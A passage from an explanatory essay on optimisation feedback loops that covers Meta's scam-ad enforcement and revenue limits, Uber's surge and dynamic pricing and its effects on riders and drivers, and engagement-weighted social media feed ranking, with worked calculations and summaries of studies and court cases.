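The normal methods of finding customers also help scammers find victims. A user who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them, because Meta's software treats the click as a sign of interest. In November 2025 Horwitz bought ads asking people whether they wanted a 10 per cent weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000 per cent a year. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variations, including one with the words "a steady weekly income with our proven system". The software would have tested them all and moved the money to whichever did best. Horwitz declined, but the original ads still reached more than 20,000 people.

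### The limit on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would lose the company more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue in the first half of the year. Reuters put this at about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

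If the team did treat it as a limit, its task was an optimisation problem. For each suspicious advertiser, let h be the harm that a ban would prevent and r the revenue it would cost. Let x be 1 for a ban and 0 otherwise:

maximise the sum of h·x
subject to the sum of r·x ≤ $135 million.

The team should start with the advertisers whose removal prevents the most harm per dollar of lost revenue, and stop when the lost revenue reaches $135 million. The shadow price of the limit is the additional harm the team could prevent if it were allowed to lose one more dollar.

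Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $3.5 billion every six months. If each ban cost Meta all of the advertiser's spending, the team could remove less than 4 per cent of these ads. But the next ad in the auction would fill the space. If it paid 80 per cent as much, each dollar of banned advertising would cost Meta only 20 cents, and the team could remove $675 million of these ads, or 19 per cent.

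Meta's other targets make it harder to believe that the limit was strict. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, then to 6 per cent in 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. The planned fall for 2025 was 2.8 percentage points, nearly 19 times the limit. Meta could have met both this target and a strict limit if other ads replaced most of the lost revenue or if the limit covered only part of its enforcement. Otherwise the limit must have been flexible, as Stone says.

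The limit protected Meta's revenue, however firm it was. It also gave honest advertisers some protection, because mistaken bans counted towards it. The cost fell on users who lost money to the remaining scams. A scammer who keeps buying ads presumably takes more from victims than the ads cost, so removing another dollar of scam advertising would probably save users more than a dollar, but those savings do not appear in Meta's accounts.

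In the clinic, a minimum number of long consultations protected patients from an objective that did not account for them. Here the objective is to reduce harm, and the limit protects Meta's revenue. Meta could instead have maximised revenue subject to a cap on scam ads. The limits could be set so that both versions led to the same bans, but the results would differ if fraud increased. Suppose the value of scam ads over six months rose from $3.5 billion to $5 billion. With a limit on lost revenue, Meta would still lose $135 million, and users would see most of the additional scams. A cap on scam ads would prevent users from seeing more of them, but Meta would lose more revenue.

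Meta's experience in China suggests stronger enforcement could work. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19 to 9 per cent of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But when an employee asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish the Chinese agencies behind many of the harmful ads, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

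### Fines and verification

Meta expected to pay fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, far less than the ads earned in a year. In 2024, Taiwan required large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser. According to the documents, the fine for each unverified scam ad would be $180,000. Meta's staff calculated that these fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

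Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that its stricter rules had reduced investment scam ads by 96 per cent. Meta's own tests in markets that required verification found that scam ads fell immediately by up to 29 per cent. The two figures are compatible because Taiwan also introduced its own AI scanning system and a portal for public reports, and its figure covers only one type of scam.

When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its software showed some of their ads more often to users in other countries, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. Budget pacing alone could cause this shift. When a campaign can no longer run in one of its countries, its spending falls behind schedule, so the controller raises its bids until it wins enough auctions in the remaining countries.

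Regulators also need a way to tell whether a platform is improving. Japanese officials used to search Meta's public Ad Library for scams. Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads. Stone pointed out that this removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library. Users benefited, but the searches became a poor guide to how many scams remained under other search terms, as Goodhart's law would predict.

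### Courts and regulators in 2026

American courts have not settled whether Meta is liable for scam ads. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose likeness appears in thousands of fraudulent ads, argues that Meta loses this protection because its AI tools improved and personalised the ads. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that Meta had destroyed or lost data that could have shown how its tools changed the ads, according to The Straits Times' *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case*. The judge called this gross negligence but did not find that Meta had intended any harm.

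The Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit group, sued Meta in Washington, DC, in April. The group cites the revenue limit and the penalty bids, and accuses Meta of misleading users about their safety (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). Other claims have failed on legal grounds. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action because federal securities law barred its state claims. In August a California judge dismissed another suit over fake investment advice but let the plaintiffs amend it (Price, 2026, *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again*).

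In another case, Meta argues that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users away from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). The results in China and Taiwan suggest that Meta could remove many more scams than it does, although nobody could remove all of them.

The largest threat to Meta's revenue comes from Europe. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that, in its provisional view, Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. The Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Meta had identified scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but the risk stayed largely the same, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing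 to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The Commission wants Meta to detect scams better, verify who is behind its ads and make scams easier to report.

Meta rejected the findings. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026) quotes Stone's reply that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. The removal total is hard to interpret, because it rises both when enforcement improves and when scammers submit more ads. Meta had earlier told Reuters that user reports of scam ads fell by 58 per cent over 18 months. That measure is also confounded, since people may stop reporting ads if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scam messages.

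If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, which is $7.9 billion at 2024 revenue. The largest possible fine is therefore about equal to the highest estimated first-year cost of worldwide verification. Meta could instead verify only advertisers whose ads it shows to users in the EU, but the Taiwanese results suggest that some of the scams would then move to users elsewhere.

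## Ride-hailing prices and drivers' pay

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber also use a feedback loop that raises fares where cars are scarce and lowers them when the shortage ends, which Uber calls surge pricing. Surge pricing provides some of the best evidence that a pricing loop can leave people better off overall, although most of the benefit goes to riders. Uber has since begun to calculate the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately, and the evidence on that change is much less favourable to drivers.

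### How surge pricing works

Uber's software records where people open the app and request trips, where each logged-in driver is, and whether that driver is free. It uses these positions to estimate how long a rider would wait for a car. When requests exceed the free cars nearby, it multiplies the normal fare by a number above one, so at a multiplier of 1.5 a £10 trip costs £15. In Houston in 2017, the multiplier could change every two minutes and differ between areas only 400 metres across, according to Castillo's draft study *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (2020).

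Some riders respond to the higher fare at once by waiting or taking a bus. Drivers, who see the surge areas on a map in the app, respond more slowly. In *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver Partners*, Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) found that seeing this map explained between 10 and 60 per cent of drivers' decisions about where to go. The multiplier comes down as requests fall and free cars arrive.

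If surge pricing worked only through drivers, their delay in responding would limit how fast it could correct errors. By Kennaway's rule for delays, a simple controller with a ten-minute lag could remove only about a tenth of an error each minute. Surge pricing can react faster than that because riders respond to price changes sooner than drivers do.

### Wild goose chases

Without some way to limit demand, a busy ride-hailing market can break down. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, explain why with a formula for the number of trips that drivers can complete. Let L be the number of drivers at work, t the average length of a trip, and T the average time a driver takes to reach the rider. Let I(T) be the number of free drivers needed to keep pickup times at T. Each trip occupies a driver for t + T minutes, so the number of trips per minute is

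S = (L − I(T)) / (t + T).

With a longer pickup time, fewer drivers need to be idle, which raises the fraction's numerator, but each trip takes up more of a driver's time, which raises the denominator.

Suppose 100 drivers are working in a district and trips last 15 minutes. When 40 cars are free, the nearest is four minutes away on average, but when only 10 are free, it is eight minutes away.

| Pickup time | Free drivers | Driving to a rider | Carrying a rider | Trips per hour |
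|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 40 | 13 | 47 | 189 |
| 7 minutes | 13 | 28 | 59 | 237 |
| 16 minutes | 2.5 | 50 | 47 | 189 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 66 | 33 | 132 |

The drivers complete as many trips when customers wait 16 minutes as when they wait four, but with the longer wait, half the drivers are driving empty to distant customers. Castillo and colleagues call this a wild goose chase.

Suppose that at the normal fare 300 people an hour would take a car that came immediately, and that each minute of waiting deters seven of them. At any wait shorter than about 16 minutes, more people want cars than the drivers can serve, so pickup times climb until enough riders give up, and the district settles at about 190 trips an hour. If a higher fare deters 14 more people an hour, the wait falls to seven minutes and the drivers complete 237 trips an hour, so more people get a ride.

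This example keeps the number of drivers fixed. In the full model, drivers who complete fewer trips earn less, so some go home, and the remaining free cars are even farther apart.

Castillo and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, looked for this pattern in Uber's Manhattan trips from December 2016 to February 2017. For a given number of drivers, trips increased and then decreased as pickup time rose, as the formula predicts. When spare capacity dropped below a threshold derived from the theory, waits, cancellations and unserved requests all rose steeply.

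A platform that had to charge one price all week could avoid these breakdowns only by charging close to its peak price. In the paper's main calculation, that single price was higher than 92 per cent of the prices the platform would otherwise have charged. Surge pricing therefore mostly lowers fares at quiet times. A platform could also avoid the breakdowns by turning some requests away, or by refusing to send drivers beyond a certain distance and making riders queue. The published version of the paper, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, also finds that some changes to the matching software can avoid the problem.

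### Who gains from surge pricing

Castillo used Uber's records of about half a million trips in central Houston from 16 March to 8 April 2017 to measure the effects on each group. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, had left the city, so riders and drivers had no other large platform to switch to.

Castillo estimated how riders respond to price by using the fact that Uber rounded the multiplier. If software rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, calculated values of 1.249 and 1.251 become 1.2 and 1.3, so riders in almost identical conditions see different prices. A simple comparison of busy and quiet times would be misleading, because the multiplier is high when demand is high. Experiments by Uber and by other researchers provided estimates of longer-term responses, such as how often people open the app when fares are generally lower. Castillo put all these estimates into a model of the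 city and simulated it with surge pricing and with a uniform price level chosen by Uber.

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) reports that, for every $100 of fares, surge pricing made riders $3.57 better off, cost drivers 98 cents and reduced Uber's current profit by 50 cents. It raised total welfare by $2.15. Riders at every income level gained. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

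The sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions. The 2020 draft, which used data from the same city, also found that riders gained and drivers lost, but it put the gain at $5.25 and the loss at $1.81. The whole effect is also small compared with the value of the service. *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation*, a review, cites an estimate that American riders gained $1.60 in value, beyond what they paid, for every dollar spent on UberX, Uber's standard service.

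The draft gives three reasons why riders gain and drivers lose from surge pricing. It saves both groups time, but riders are often hurrying to an appointment or an airport, whereas a driver's hour was worth only slightly more than the minimum wage. It also directs scarce cars to the riders who will pay most for them, which does little for drivers because one trip is much like another to them. Finally, it lets Uber set a lower average fare without causing wild goose chases.

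The last reason depends on what Uber would do without surge pricing. In the draft, Castillo assumed that Uber would choose the uniform price that was best for riders, because its actual price level was best for riders and well below the one that would have maximised short-run profit. A company trying to win customers might well price that way. The estimates therefore describe surge pricing by a company that was then putting riders ahead of immediate profit, and they may not hold once its priorities change.

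Surge pricing can also redistribute money among drivers. Tang reports in *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* that it led part-time drivers to work 17 per cent more hours and earn 21.3 per cent more a week. Full-time drivers worked 2 per cent less and earned 7.8 per cent less. Hourly earnings therefore rose by nearly 4 per cent for part-timers and fell by about 6 per cent for full-timers.

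### Separate prices for riders and drivers

When Uber started in Britain, a trip's fare depended on its distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20 per cent and later 25. Drivers could therefore work out their pay from the fare. At the 25 per cent rate, if Uber raised a fare by £4, it kept £1 of the increase and the driver got £3.

Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The software now calculates the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and Uber keeps the difference. The calculations use the locations, the time, the chance that the rider or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

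Under a fixed share, Uber could increase its income from a trip only by raising the fare, which also raised the driver's pay. With separate amounts, it can also gain by offering the driver less, as long as somebody nearby accepts. Software designed to maximise revenue would therefore treat the driver's pay as a cost to minimise. Evidence on pay is needed to establish whether Uber's software does this.

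Uber and its critics also disagree about how personalised these prices are. On a call with investors in February 2024, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi described "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behavioural patterns. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*, a spokesperson later said that he had meant drivers' preferences, and that it was "categorically false" to suggest that Uber used personal data to set prices.

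### What the Oxford study found

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used their right under European and British law to request a copy of the data Uber held on them, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers. They then shared the data with researchers at the University of Oxford. Because it came from Uber's own systems, it included fares that the app no longer shows to drivers.

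Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose ruling the Supreme Court later upheld, also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. From 2020 to 2024, average pay before costs such as fuel and insurance was £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's. The difference implies that drivers spent about 46 per cent of their working time waiting without pay.

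Binns and colleagues compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after it:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Real hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Hourly pay of 114 drivers who worked in both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |

The first measure fell by 14 per cent and the second by only 3, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers who worked in both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and the other 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues do not state whether the figures for this group allow for inflation.

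Uber's median share of a fare rose to 29 per cent, although its average share stayed at 25 per cent and Uber has said that its share remained stable. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The higher shares were concentrated on expensive trips, which an average of percentages can conceal. For example, if Uber takes 25 per cent of a £10 fare and of a £30 fare, it gets £10 in all and the drivers get £30. If it switches to 15 per cent of the first and 35 per cent of the second, the average percentage is still 25, but Uber gets £12 and the drivers get £28.

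Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept after paying drivers rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. Dynamic pricing probably caused only part of this increase. The earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic and a time when Uber took only 20 per cent, and the researchers do not say that they adjusted for the high inflation between the two periods.

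Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained models on one year's trips to predict pay in the next, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and scored them with R². A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that always guesses the average scores 0. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. Pay was still predictable, but it followed new rules, which an experienced driver would have had to learn without the researchers' pooled data.

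The study cannot show how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing, because it has no comparison group and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed at the same time. Drivers told the researchers that many new drivers had joined, which would lengthen drivers' waits under any pricing rule. The 258 volunteers were also a small fraction of Britain's 100,000 or so Uber drivers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to volunteer. The finding about unequal shares is firmer, since a fixed commission could not have produced it.

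Drivers' longer waits also fit the wild goose chase formula. In the example, a four-minute pickup requires 40 free drivers. Extra free drivers shorten riders' waits and cost Uber almost nothing, because it does not pay drivers to wait. An objective that counts riders' time but not drivers' will favour having too many drivers.

### American evidence

American studies have measured drivers' pay and the platforms' share at single points in time. Consumer Reports had volunteers order trips from union drivers in Portland, Oregon, and compared the riders' receipts with the drivers'. Uber and Lyft kept between 43 and 49.5 per cent of each fare, far more than the British average. Part of that share may not be income for the companies, because the city imposes fees on trips, and the union members may not be representative of other drivers.

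HR&Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025) put Uber drivers' gross earnings in 2024 at $29.35 an hour in Chicago, $27.83 in Philadelphia and $29.08 in Portland. After costs of $6.34 an hour in Chicago and $6.54 in Philadelphia, drivers kept about $23 and $21. One year's averages cannot show whether a new pricing system raised or lowered pay.

### The collective action of September 2026

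In September 2026 a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange took Uber to court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries, including Britain, France and Germany. According to the extract published by the court, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the claim covers any driver in those countries who has completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020.

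The claim is mainly about data protection. The foundation alleges that Uber unlawfully lets software decide drivers' pay and allocate trips without human involvement, that it trained the software on drivers' personal data without a legal basis, and that for more than two years it sent their data to the United States without proper safeguards. It wants Uber to stop the first two practices, destroy the data and compensate drivers. The court could find these practices illegal even if they had not reduced anyone's pay.

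The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. In Oxera's preliminary report, 66.7 per cent of the British drivers in the data lost an average of £5,337 a year in income, and 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers lost an average of €7,508. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (2026) reports that affected drivers' real hourly pay fell by £3.44 in Britain and €7.15 in the Netherlands. These averages overstate the effect on a typical driver because they cover only drivers who lost income. The figures also do not independently confirm the Oxford results, since the drivers' data came through the same kind of request and the same campaign.

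Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations, according to Diario Libre's *Los conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema* (2026). A spokesperson said that drivers see the destination and the pay before they accept a trip and are free to refuse it, that most of the fare still goes to them, and that Uber's share has stayed stable. Uber's average share could be stable even if drivers lose on expensive trips. In August the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, a case that did not concern pay. Uber plans to appeal.

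### Drivers who log off together

Drivers can also manipulate the surge loop to raise their fares. The software counts only drivers who are logged in, so a group waiting at an airport can create an apparent shortage by logging off at the same moment. In the example district, if 30 of the 40 free drivers log off without moving their cars, the estimated pickup time doubles from four minutes to eight. The multiplier rises, and the drivers log back on and accept trips at the higher fare. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, as in the cobra example, with the count of free drivers as the manipulated measure.

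A driver who was already waiting unpaid loses very little by logging off for a few minutes, and riders pay the higher fares. The drivers have to trust one another, because anyone who stays logged in can take the first surge fare alone. It is easier to keep an agreement in an airport car park, where they can talk and see one another. Uber could continue to count drivers who have only just logged off, but the software would then respond more slowly when drivers actually go home. Setting drivers' pay separately from fares also weakens the tactic, because a higher fare no longer guarantees the driver higher pay.

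### Caps, pay floors and disclosure

Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore have capped or banned surge pricing, and the Chinese platform DiDi replaced it with queues. The Houston and Manhattan studies predict, rather than measure, the effect of a ban. Riders would be worse off because the platform would either charge more at quiet times or let waits grow at busy times. In the example district, a cap that blocked the fare increase would reduce trips by nearly 50 an hour. Castillo estimates that drivers would gain slightly from a uniform price if Uber were free to set it high enough.

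A pay floor protects drivers more directly, but its effect depends on which hours it covers. With a minimum of £12 for each hour spent on trips or driving to them, a driver who waits half the time could earn as little as £6 an hour overall. If the minimum also covered waiting, Uber would have a reason to limit the number of idle drivers. Portland sets minimum pay, but the platforms there kept more than 40 per cent of the fares that Consumer Reports tested, because minimum pay rules don't limit what riders are charged. Drivers' gross hourly earnings in Portland were also close to those in Chicago and Philadelphia, though the cities differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of the minimum.

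Disclosure would at least let drivers see how fares are split. Around the end of 2024, Uber began to show British drivers its average share for each week, after subtracting passengers' discounts and outside fees. Binns and colleagues left both out of their calculation, so the figures are not directly comparable. A weekly average also hides their finding that Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares. A Colorado law goes further by requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. Drivers there can refuse a trip that pays badly, but if enough others are waiting nearby, one of them will probably take it.

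## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social network is usually free to use, so its software influences people through the choice and order of posts, rather than through prices as ride-hailing software does. The company earns advertising revenue as long as people keep coming back, but nobody can calculate how one post will affect whether a user is still there next year. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that the software needs a goal it can apply to each post. Most large platforms use engagement, meaning what a user does with a post, such as clicking, replying, sharing or watching.

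### The ranking rule

For each post it could show, the software predicts how likely this user is to respond in each of several ways. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The p's are probabilities or expected viewing times, and the w's are weights that the company chooses. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Facebook has described combining a "few dozen predictions" into one "relevancy score", according to Search Engine Journal. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and states that in practice the formula often has hundreds of further terms.

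Suppose the software has two posts to rank for one user:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Chance of a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Political post | 6% | 6% | 1% |

If a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a comment 15, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45 and the political post scores 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.51, so the political post ranks first. If a reaction is worth 4 points, the political post still leads, by 0.45 to 0.43. The photo moves ahead only when a reaction is worth less than 3.5 points. At 1.5 points, for example, the photo scores 0.38 and the political post 0.30. Similarly, the clinic's best plan stayed the same until the check-up fee passed £60.

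### Facebook's weights from 2017 to 2020

This example uses reaction weights that Facebook used, which Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstructed from internal documents in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* for The Washington Post. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, and replies to a post as up to 30.

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that late that year, users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Facebook responded with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for likes, comments and other interactions. It said it wanted to encourage conversations between family and friends. The Wall Street Journal (2021) describes the switch as one of the biggest changes Facebook had made to its feed.

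Facebook then lowered the reaction weights in stages:

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Love and sad reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weight that year, but Facebook was reluctant to treat some emotions as worth less than others. Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click the angry face to show that they disliked something, but each click led the software to show them more of it.

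Reason (2021) argues that the focus on anger is misleading, because love reactions had the same weight and were about 25 times as common. Anger therefore contributed little to total points across Facebook. But a ranking depends on differences between posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the worst ones. If the political post in the example gets only angry reactions and the photo gets only love reactions, the September 2020 weights give the photo 0.39 and the political post 0.21.

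After that change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed the same. Facebook adjusted other weights at the same time, so the angry face's new weight may not account for the whole improvement.

### How users and publishers respond to the weights

The software learns to predict what users will do from their responses to earlier posts, which it had chosen itself. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest how this could go wrong on X, formerly Twitter. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average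 correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values. The values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

Epstein and colleagues think arguments may be the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies had almost no correlation with their values, probably because people often reply in order to disagree. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement in the study, but if a reply counted as 27 likes and everything else as one, they would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. A user who argues with a post would then see more posts like it, argue with some of those, and be shown still more.

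The researchers have not tested this loop in an experiment, and their data on personal engagement are thin, with 961 events from 149 people.

The second loop involves the people who write posts, since anyone who wants a large audience has a reason to find out which posts the ranking weights favour. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that Facebook's new metric had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Ranking alone could produce that pattern, even if publishers changed nothing. There is clearer evidence that some people adapted. Facebook's own research found political figures "weaponizing" the angry reaction, and users posted comments such as "yes" or a single full stop because each counted as 15 likes. Cunningham and colleagues describe operators, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, who ran popular pages for American ethnic and religious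 groups and filled them with copied posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

### What Twitter's algorithm selected

A feed may contain angry tweets simply because the user follows angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, separated this from the effect of ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also used Twitter's data service to request the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed.

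The users then rated all of these tweets in random order. They reported which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet affected their view of each side. The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's choices and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations of the ratings for the most recent tweets.

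| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet the algorithm chose angrier than about 68 per cent of the recent ones. Labelling the tweets with GPT-4 gave similar results. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political choices less than the political tweets they would have seen in a chronological feed.

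Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's feed, but almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People asked to design their own feed might therefore choose one that rarely challenges them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had far fewer hostile tweets and did not increase users' exposure to their own side.

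The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. Civil tweets from the other side may simply have been scarce. The volunteers were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced engagement ranking with a newest-first feed for some Facebook and Instagram users. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, report that over three months these users spent an average of 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not change detectably.

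In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

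The accounts people followed may explain why switching the algorithm off did not undo its earlier influence. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people new to it began to follow conservative activists. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had already picked up. However, the two groups had initially chosen different feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

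### Experiments that rerank the feed

Other researchers have kept the platform's feed and changed the order of particular posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified political posts expressing contempt for the other party, support for political violence or similar attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

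A week later, users who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Surveys within the feed also found less anger and sadness in the first group and more in the second, though these effects had gone by the end. Showing users fewer or more of the posts had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X.

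*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, in which 9,386 people used five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, and lowered an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

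The researchers note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of growth. The comparison makes a very small effect sound large. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read their feeds on phones.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, and such feelings may pass without changing general attitudes. The later experiments measured more lasting attitudes, which are harder to shift. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Many experiments are too small to detect an effect of that size, so finding no significant change does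 not rule one out.

A chronological feed also removes more than the engagement weights, because platforms use other terms in their formulas to demote spam and unreliable sources. In the 2020 experiment, untrustworthy content rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, while uncivil content fell on Facebook. These changes could have had opposite effects on users' attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content, cutting exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent.

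All of these experiments leave out the effect of the weights on publishers. When a few thousand people get a different feed, everyone else still writes for the usual one. So even a chronological feed consists of recent posts by people who may have spent years learning what the algorithm rewards. The experiments can estimate the effect of changing one user's feed, but changing everyone's feed might have a larger effect.

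### Do clicks show what people want?

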